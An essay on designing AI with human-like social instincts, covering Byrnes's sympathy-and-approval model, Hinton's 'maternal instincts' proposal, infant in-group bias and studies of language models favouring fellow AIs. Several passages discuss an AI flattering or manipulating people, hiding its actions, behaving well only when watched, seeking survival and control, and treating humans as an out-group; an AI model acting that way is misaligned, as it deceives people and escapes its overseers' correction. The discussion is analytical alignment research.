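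The theory may also be too flexible to test easily. A reader of *Social drives 1* asked how someone can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes answered that the setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves between aspects of a person. For example, someone can condemn Genghis Khan's killings and admire his leadership in the same sentence. Even if that is true, a setting that can change so quickly could fit almost any mixture of kindness and cruelty. Byrnes doubts that ordinary psychology experiments could show whether the theory is right. He would look for the circuit directly, for instance by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing which neurons it signals.

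### How sympathy fails

Byrnes thinks people can stop sympathising with someone who is suffering for several reasons besides a hostile setting. They may not think about the sufferer at all. They may pay attention to the sufferer but not see a person, for example because they focus on a deformity or regard the sufferer as an automaton. They may also see the sufferer as too unimportant to produce much arousal, or wrongly believe that the sufferer is doing fine.

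People also have a motive to avoid feeling sympathy. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and a person can feel better either by relieving the suffering or by ignoring it, which is often easier. In Byrnes's account, people may likewise persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is not fully human, or is not really suffering. Sympathy can therefore contribute to dehumanisation, and making it stronger would increase the temptation to escape it.

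Byrnes thinks other drives help people resist that temptation. The drive for approval makes it pleasant to imagine being a compassionate person whom others admire. Anxiety can keep people's attention on a problem they would rather ignore, and love may have a similar effect.

Even when sympathy works, it can lead someone to help the person in front of them at another's expense, or to make that person feel better now but worse later. Paul Bloom, who helped run the original helper and hinderer experiment, made a similar argument in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*. Byrnes agrees that people should be more impartial, but thinks the "rational compassion" Bloom prefers comes largely from the same sympathy Bloom criticises.

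Sympathy can also extend too far. Byrnes's examples include concern for the welfare of teddy bears and, more controversially, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of the chatbot LaMDA. An AI that controls a lot of resources could harm people by making such a mistake, because any resources it used for teddy bears would be unavailable to them.

### Whether an AI would see people as its own kind

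An AI with human social instincts would need some way to decide who triggers them. Byrnes thinks people rely on a collection of imperfect detectors for this. The detectors respond reliably to family members and not to bacteria, with mixed results in between. Many people treat a pet almost as a relative, while workers on a factory farm may not feel that way about the animals there.

In an online exchange, Byrnes considered an AI that developed its instincts in a simulated world, among other AIs of similar power. Cooperation might favour social instincts there, as it presumably did among human ancestors. If the AI then met humans, it might treat them as part of its in-group, as an out-group, or as things its social instincts did not apply to. Byrnes said he had no idea which would happen, and thought nobody could tell in advance. The other participant replied that if the simulation contained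 realistic humans, it would be odd for the AI not to recognise real ones, since people readily see minds in animals and even in moving shapes.

That reply addresses whether an AI would recognise that people have minds, but not whether it would be on their side. People usually recognise their enemies as human, and an AI could likewise know that humans think and feel but still treat them as rivals to its own kind.

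By 2026 Byrnes had a more direct answer, which was to aim the detectors at humans. Engineers can already build software that recognises faces and speech, and the AI's reward function could use such software to trigger the AI's social instincts. He would have it respond to people but not to animals, because he thinks an AI that cares about people will treat animals as well as people want it to. This would make the AI's treatment of animals depend on human partiality, which has not served farm animals well.

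### Editing the instincts

Byrnes has always proposed copying only some human instincts into AI. He would leave out bloodlust and teenage angst, for example, and currently thinks that an AI should have sympathy and approval but neither schadenfreude nor provocation. In his model, this looks simple to do by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting so that it is always positive. In the example of the burnt hand, the reward would then be −5 whatever the colleague had done. Byrnes thinks sympathy for victims would still give such an AI enough reason to stop bullies.

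However, if people recognise a feeling in others by drawing on the same feeling in themselves, an AI built without spite might fail to recognise it. Byrnes thinks the AI might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, unless engineers can find another way to teach it what spite is.

Making the setting permanently positive would also prevent only one of the failures of sympathy that Byrnes describes, which is enjoying a stranger's suffering. The AI could still neglect people because it was not thinking about them, did not register them as people, considered them unimportant or misjudged how they were doing.

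Sympathy could be dangerous even if it extended to everyone. Byrnes imagines that a powerful AI that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce suffering might strap people to tables and keep them on heroin. He therefore relies on the desire for approval to limit sympathy. In humans, he argues, this desire grows into pride, respect for other people's wishes and a habit of following norms, which stop most people from forcing happiness on others.

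An AI that wants people's approval may flatter them or, if it is powerful enough, manipulate them into adoring it. Byrnes also takes seriously the worry that people behave well partly because they fear getting caught, a fear that wouldn't restrain an AI that could hide anything it did. But he notes that people sometimes try to live up to the standards of a fictional character or a religious figure, whom they can't deceive or brainwash. He concludes that pride in one's own virtue could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers set up the AI's motives correctly.

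Byrnes's favourite plan in 2026 is an AI that takes pride in being honest and in understanding things. Its reward function would make confusion unpleasant and insight enjoyable, and its social drives would turn this into a wish to share what it found. It would then study the dangers of more powerful AI and discuss the options with people, even when they disliked its conclusions. Byrnes admits that he modelled this temperament partly on his own. He expects the plan to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives he knows of seem worse.

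Neither social instincts nor a loving upbringing would be enough alone. Human instincts develop alongside a human upbringing, and Byrnes points out that people have raised chimpanzees and wolves in affectionate homes, sometimes with terrible results. An AI would also keep learning after its "childhood", so its character would depend on what the outside world rewarded. If generous AIs had to compete with selfish ones, companies might be tempted to make each new version a little less generous.

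### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made a simpler and much better-known proposal at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, when he called for AI with "maternal instincts". According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he argued that people will not be able to keep machines subservient once the machines are smarter than people. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, whatever its other goals.

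Hinton looked for a case in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it, and could think of only one, a mother and her baby. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said (Fortune, 2025). He thought that an AI mother might be able to remove her own maternal instinct, but that most would not want to, because they would not want people to die.

An agent that cares about something usually has a reason to go on caring about it, since otherwise it would stop protecting it. This argument is sound, but it applies to any strong motive. An AI mother who was hostile to her children's rivals would have the same kind of reason to stay hostile.

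*Entrepreneur* reports that Hinton suggested training AI to have these instincts but said he did not know how to do it technically. He has therefore described a disposition that training should produce, but not a reward function or prior for producing it. He and Byrnes may want similar things, but Byrnes has spent years trying to specify the mechanism.

One of Hinton's later remarks suggests a mechanism. In an interview published that December (Zhao, 2025), he said that evolution had put enormous effort into shaping maternal instincts, and that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying. In Byrnes's terms, the crying produces a negative reward. If so, the instinct has the weakness that Byrnes finds in sympathy. A mother can end the unpleasantness by comforting the baby or by going where she can't hear it, so she needs some further motive to stay.

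Hinton told Zhao that he had held this view for only a few months, but he has kept to it since. In 2026 he was still calling for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother (TechCentral.ie, 2026). At a science festival in Tenerife that October, he called on developers to give AI a lasting concern for people. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, he also questioned whether a protective drive could survive in a system that can rewrite its own code. He had been less doubtful in 2025, when he said that most AI mothers would choose to keep the instinct.

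Hinton supports containing AI as well as building instincts into it. A week before the Tenerife speech, he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack (Constantin, 2026, *‘We're creating alien beings’*). Containment would be useful whether or not anyone learns to build a caring machine.

### Objections to the artificial mother

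Futurism's *Mommy Issues* calls Hinton's theory strange. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a more substantial objection in 2025, when she told CNN that Hinton had framed the issue wrongly and argued for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Being a baby is not a dignified position for an adult. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or what is good for it. Human mothers also expect their children to grow up and run their own lives. If AI remained far more capable than people, its "children" might never do so.

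Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He had long argued that engineers should hardwire an AI's objectives, including submission to humans and empathy, which he compared to animal instincts. Hinton, however, thinks submission will fail. LeCun also suggested that, as a side effect, parental instincts lead people and many animals to look after helpless creatures of other species. AI would need a similar instinct, since humans would not be its offspring.

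There is also evidence that parental care can make animals more aggressive. Nursing mice and rats often attack intruders they would otherwise tolerate. In 2011 Jennifer Hahn-Holbrook and colleagues reported a similar effect in women. Each participant could punish a rude opponent, who was secretly working with the researchers, with bursts of noise. Breastfeeding mothers gave louder and longer bursts than mothers who used formula or women who had never been pregnant. Michael Gilead and Nira Liberman reported in 2014 that reminding people of caregiving increased their bias against an out-group when that group posed a threat.

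These findings connect care with hostility to threats rather than to everyone outside the family. The opponent in the noise experiment had behaved badly, and an intruder near a nest may kill the young. A mother can be devoted to her own child and still be kind to other people's children. The human evidence is also limited, and mothers who breastfeed may differ from other women in ways besides breastfeeding.

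A maternal AI would need to know who its children were. If they included everyone, it would have no human outsiders to resent, but it might still treat some people harshly because it saw them as a danger to the rest. If each company or country trained an AI to mother its own people, everyone else would be an outsider to it. Hinton's analogy does not settle whom the AI would count as its children, because mothers do not usually love all babies equally.

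## The argument from infant bias to AI design

A designer who worries about adult prejudice might hope to avoid it by copying only what people have before culture reaches them. If infants already favour those who resemble them, copying only the inborn part would not keep partiality out. That thought leads to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human starting points include parochial evaluation, perhaps even a negative welfare weight for dissimilar others.
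2. A faithful copy of those starting points in an AI would include the same leaning.
3. In a powerful AI, that leaning would do serious harm.
4. So designers should not copy human starting points unedited.

The argument in this section is a reconstruction. Published work contains pieces of it, but apparently nobody has made the full argument from infant studies to AI design. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes reaches much the same conclusion when he warns against "slavishly copying" human social instincts, but he doesn't base it on infant studies. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) makes a similar point about adults, who often have biases, such as racial discrimination, that they reject and would want an artificial moral agent to avoid.

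Kidney exchanges also show how the third premise could be true without any hostility. In an exchange, patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors, and an algorithm chooses the swaps. If the algorithm gave familiar kinds of patient a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.99, the familiar patient would get the kidney whenever two patients were otherwise equal, whereas a doctor with so slight a preference might never act on it.

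The second premise depends on what "copy" means. An AI that merely began with knowledge of human values, as *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) proposes, could know that people favor similar others without sharing that bias. The premise holds only if the copied starting point shapes what the AI values. The harm then depends on whether that starting point acts as a prior or as a reward function.

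### Unlearning a hostile prior

Suppose an AI has to learn how much weight to give the welfare of people unlike those it knows. Its prior for this weight has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.25, which gives a probability of about one in six that the right weight is positive. Each time the AI observes people approving of someone helping a dissimilar stranger, it treats this as a reading of +1, meaning that the stranger counts fully. People may approve out of politeness or habit, so the AI assigns each reading a high variance of 4.

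If both the prior and the readings follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule counts each in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The prior's precision is 4 and each reading's is 0.25, so the prior counts for as much as 16 readings. After *n* readings,

estimate = (16 × (−0.5) + *n* × 1) / (16 + *n*) = (*n* − 8) / (*n* + 16).

The estimate reaches zero after 8 readings and 0.9 after 224. An AI that began at zero with the same variance would reach 0.9 after 144, so the hostile start adds 80 readings. The table shows two other starting points.

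| Starting estimate | Variance | Readings needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 224 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 64 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 14 |

An AI's confidence in its starting estimate can matter more than the estimate itself. An AI that starts out hostile but very unsure becomes kind after 14 readings, while one that starts out confidently indifferent needs 144. But a handful of people who approved of cruelty could also persuade the unsure AI to be cruel.

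Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) point out in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* that when a system is already acting on the world, a better starting point makes it safer because it needs fewer examples. By the same reasoning, a worse starting point makes it riskier. The AI in the example counts a stranger's loss as a gain until its eighth reading, and it may be making decisions during that time.

The numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the welfare weight that infants give dissimilar others, or how much contrary evidence would change it.

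### Strangers the AI knows nothing about

Learners tend to have the least evidence about outsiders. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built this imbalance into a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. Their learner mostly watched its relatives and its own group. In runs of 500 to 2,000 observed decisions, it quickly worked out what those agents valued but remained significantly uncertain about the other group's values. The simulation concerned what outsiders value, not how much they matter, but a learner that rarely sees outsiders will have little evidence about either.

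With no readings, the AI's estimate stays at its prior of −0.5. At that weight, it would give up one unit of its own welfare to make a stranger lose more than two. If people have never expressed a view on how to treat an unfamiliar kind of being, such as a new sort of digital mind or an animal that nobody has studied, the AI might have no readings for it.

The AI might generalise from beings it knows more about. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) assumes that people's moral principles vary around a group average, so evidence about some members can improve guesses about the rest. Similarly, an AI that had seen people approve of kindness to many sorts of foreigner might raise its estimate of how much they would approve of kindness to a new sort. But it would have to treat the new beings as similar to those it had already seen, and a digital mind may not seem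 much like a foreigner.

A hostile prior can also cut off the evidence that would correct it. An AI that sees no value in helping strangers will rarely help one, so it will rarely find out that people approve.

### The same bias in a reward function

The bias could instead be in the reward function, so that the AI loses half a point whenever a dissimilar person gains one unit of welfare. After 224 readings, the AI may correctly conclude that people want it to give strangers a weight of 0.9, but the penalty will stay the same.

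If an AI learned the way Byrnes thinks the brain does, any good intentions toward strangers would not last. According to *Social drives 1*, a learner soon unlearns a desire unless it matches a lasting pattern in the reward function. An AI that had come to wish strangers well would lose that desire because their good fortune would keep feeling bad to it.

Adding a reward for approval could hide the problem. If helping a stranger by one unit also earned 0.8 points of approval, the AI would gain 0.3 points for helping in public and lose 0.5 for helping in private. It would pass any test in which it knew that people were watching. Byrnes hopes that pride in its own virtue could make such an AI behave well unobserved, but here the pride would have to be worth more than 0.5 points each time it helped.

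The infant experiments can't show whether the preference for similar others is a prior or a reward, so a designer who copied it would not know whether experience could correct it.

### If the infant findings don't hold up

A critic could reject the first premise because other laboratories have struggled to repeat the puppet-choice results and independent teams have not confirmed the harm study. But much of the evidence for inborn kindness comes from the same task, and the 37-laboratory study found no preference for helpers. Anyone who dismisses the harm study because of its method should also dismiss many of the experiments that suggest infants are kind, which would weaken the case for copying infants' starting points.

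However, the evidence for early kindness is less weak than the evidence for early hostility. Wynn and colleagues note that one-year-olds try to comfort people in distress by stroking them or handing them a bottle or a toy. The studies of one-year-olds described here contain no comparable sign that the children set out to hurt people unlike them. The pooled estimate of infants' preference for helpers is also based on about 4,000 infants, while the harm study had fewer than 200. One can therefore consistently believe in early kindness and doubt early hostility.

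That position still allows a weaker form of the first premise, that infants favour what is familiar. The studies of language support this form better, and it is strong enough for the kidney example.

Designers don't have to be certain of the argument before they act on it. Even a one in five chance that a copied instinct included a negative weight for outsiders would justify testing for one before building the instinct into a powerful system. Doubts about the infant studies make such tests more useful, since designers can't rely on psychology to know what they are copying.

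### Copying only the kind part

The obvious response to the argument is to give AI human kindness without the bias toward similar others. This works to some extent for an algorithm with a list of inputs. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* explains that the researchers left race out of their patient descriptions so the algorithm could not learn to use it directly. They acknowledge that subtler forms of bias could remain. For example, a patient's address might reveal much the same information.

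The parts of an instinct are harder to separate. In the first experiment of the harm study, infants' choices reversed depending on the target. In total, 23 of 48 infants chose the helper, so there was no general liking for helpfulness for an AI design to copy. The infants seem to have made a single kind of judgment that switched direction depending on how they felt about the target. Two separate mechanisms could produce the same numbers, but the circuit Byrnes proposes for adults also has a single mechanism with a friend-or-enemy switch.

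If this setting is fixed at "friend", as Byrnes suggests, an AI should prefer the dog that returned the ball, whichever rabbit had dropped it. That would be a clear improvement on the infants. But the reward in his model also depends on arousal, or how important the other person seems. Suppose arousal is 0.5 for someone the AI knows well and 0.05 for a stranger. If each feels −10, the AI's reward is −5 for the acquaintance and −0.5 for the stranger. The stranger's pain still lowers the AI's reward, but the AI would let nine strangers suffer to spare one acquaintance the same pain.

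An AI that treats everyone as a friend treats cruel people as friends too. Suppose it knows a bully well and gives his feelings a weight of 0.5, while the victim is a stranger whose feelings get a weight of 0.05. If the bully feels +6 and the victim feels −10, the AI's reward is 0.5 × 6 − 0.05 × 10, or +2.5. The reward is positive because the AI shares the bully's enjoyment, even though it has no spite of its own. In this simple version of Byrnes's model, sympathy for victims can stop bullies only if the victims seem important enough.

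People could take advantage of such an AI too. *Social drives 1* points out that if you care about someone's feelings, they can manipulate you through what they feel or pretend to feel. A person who realizes that someone is faking can stop regarding them as a friend. An AI with a fixed setting would have to protect itself another way, perhaps by learning to doubt displays of distress, and it might then doubt real ones.

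Designers can similarly edit a prior to rule out negative weights, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did by restricting every weight in their model to between 0 and 1. They cite the harm study as evidence that young children value people differently, although their model can't represent the negative weight that the study suggests. A learner with this kind of prior may misunderstand spiteful people because it treats spite as impossible.

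The agent is still partial after this edit. In their model, the weight an agent gives a person is the sum of its weights on the principles that apply to that person. If an agent puts 0.2 on itself, 0.3 on kin, 0.3 on its own group and 0.2 on everyone, a sister in its group gets 0.8 and a foreign stranger gets 0.2. The agent wishes nobody harm, but it would rather give the sister one sweet than the stranger three.

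### If infants learn who is familiar

Infants' surroundings determine whom they find familiar, so infants who favour familiar people do not all favour the same ones. Perhaps an AI with a copy of this tendency would therefore inherit no particular out-group, and engineers could choose its surroundings carefully.

An online commenter worried that humans are instinctively nice to others in proportion to their similarity to themselves, so an AI with a copy of this instinct might be nice mainly to other AIs. Byrnes doubted that similarity was the cause. He thinks people like elephants because of their cute faces and the way they move, and he believes the face detector in the human brainstem mostly responds to three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. Since engineers would design an AI's detectors, he argued, they could even make it find cockroaches adorable and kittens gross.

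Engineers have that control over a detector, but they have less over what an AI learns from those it interacts with. An AI that spends most of its training working with other AIs may come to find them the most familiar. Language models already show something like this, although nobody built an infant's instincts into them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models agree with a majority more readily when it is labelled as their own group, and that the increase is largest when the group consists of fellow AIs. They also agree less with a labelled out-group than with an unlabelled majority, even when the label is arbitrary, such as "Blue" or "Green". They did not discount human majorities, possibly because training had taught them to take people seriously.

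The paper can't establish whether training causes the favouritism toward AIs or merely fails to remove it. It suggests that training AIs together could strengthen the favouritism, since they would earn rewards for cooperating with one another.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tested AI agents using minimal groups. The agents divided resources between a member of their own group and a member of another, and they favoured their own. This bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether they were dealing with humans.

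An AI often has little proof that the other party in an online conversation is human, so a safeguard that requires certainty would fail in ordinary situations. If infants learn whom to favour, the argument still applies to an AI with the same tendency, but the danger comes from its training environment as well as from the instinct.

### Partiality worth keeping

The third premise holds only if partiality is harmful, but most people think some partiality is right. In a passage that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues quote, the philosopher Thomas Nagel counts special consideration for certain people among the requirements of common sense, along with some concern for the general good. Another philosopher, Bernard Williams, considered a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and argued that the man has had "one thought too many" if he needs a moral principle to conclude that he may save his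 wife.

Partiality also has a practical defence. Parents know their own children better than anyone else, so children may do better if each family looks after its own than if every adult tries to look after every child equally. This defence depends on partiality benefiting everyone, so it applies only where it does. Cultures disagree about where that is. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues remark that some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption, while others think only a monster would hire a stranger instead of his own brother.

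These defences do little to justify the infants' bias in the puppet studies. They concern people who share a life or a history, and a puppet that likes crackers has no relationship with the baby. They also support doing more for a friend, but not wanting a stranger to lose. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues hold that morality requires some consideration even for people we dislike, and in some cases for sworn enemies.

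Whether partiality is acceptable also depends on a person's role. A teacher may save the last slice of cake for her daughter but may not give her extra marks in an exam. An AI that ranks patients or job applicants is like the teacher marking the exam. An AI that negotiates on someone's behalf is more like a lawyer, who is supposed to favour the client within limits. Designers might well want the negotiating AI to favour its client, but only its client and only while representing them. A general preference for similar or familiar people would not be limited in these ways.

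The third premise is therefore too broad, though it is convincing for negative weights and for favouring people merely because they are similar or familiar.

### Growing out of it

Many adults come to reject biases that babies show, which Wynn and colleagues credit to culture and reason. An AI that started where humans do and learned as people do might also come to reject them. *Superintelligence 20*, a guide to part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists this approach among his possible ways of giving AI good values. The AI would start with some mechanisms for forming new values and develop those values through experience.

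Human correction is often incomplete, though. Wynn and colleagues describe a study in which children aged six to eight shared four toys of different quality with another child. They often split the toys evenly, as fairness requires, but kept the two better ones. The children were being selfish rather than biased against outsiders, but their behavior shows how a learner can follow a norm and keep the motive the norm was meant to restrain. An AI with a biased reward function would have reason to look for similar loopholes.

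The model in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* suggests another difficulty. Learners who only copy the people they value tend to average out their society's existing values over the generations, so copying alone can't explain where new moral ideas come from. In the model, new ideas can come from attachments to outsiders, but a learner that starts out disliking outsiders will form fewer of these attachments.

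Reflection could also lead an AI to discard too much. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, people have reason to doubt that a value is correct if they have it only because it helped their ancestors reproduce. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad say that these arguments support drastic changes to human values, and conclude that any complete approach to aligning AI must be able to handle them. An AI that gave up favouritism because it evolved would have the same reason to give up sympathy. The case for editing out parochial leanings should therefore rest on the harm they do, not on their origin.

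*Superintelligence 20* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks it is dangerous to let an AI improve on human morality. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided moral questions for itself. At a minimum, he would choose a set of admirable dead people and tell the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He believes this would stop it from exterminating or enslaving us.

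The year 1700 is an awkward choice because many respected Europeans of the time accepted the enslavement of Africans. A standard based on the people a society admires will tend to reflect that society's view of who counts as "us". Davis could limit his choice to dead people who opposed slavery, but he would then be editing human morality by a later standard, which is the argument's own recommendation for designers.

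### No learner starts without bias

Leaving out human starting points would not make an AI neutral. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) notes that both people and algorithms have an inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond its data. Both are also prone to sampling bias, which comes from seeing unrepresentative examples. Without any assumptions, a learner could conclude nothing about new cases. Giving strangers' lives a starting value of zero may look neutral, but it would make an AI indifferent to whether they live or die.

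An AI can also pick up human partiality from its data, so designers would have to deal with it even if they never copied an infant's instincts. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* attributes its agents' bias to patterns absorbed from human data. *Truth or Tribe* (2026), which studies language models that play assigned characters, warns that such favouritism could lead the models to discount useful information from outsiders.

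So the choice is between different biases, and human ones have the advantage of being familiar. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that when an AI follows a human template, designers can draw on human experience to foresee how it might fail. People have long dealt with favouritism and feuds, for example, but an AI with unfamiliar biases could fail in ways that nobody would think to check for.

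But designers can also choose a better starting point than the one infants seem to have. They could give any being that seems able to suffer an initial weight of 0.5, with a variance of 4. By the earlier arithmetic, that weight would reach 0.9 after four approving readings. The AI would initially give some weight even to beings that people had never discussed. It would also need to lower the weight quickly when it learned that something could not suffer, to avoid wasting resources on teddy bears.
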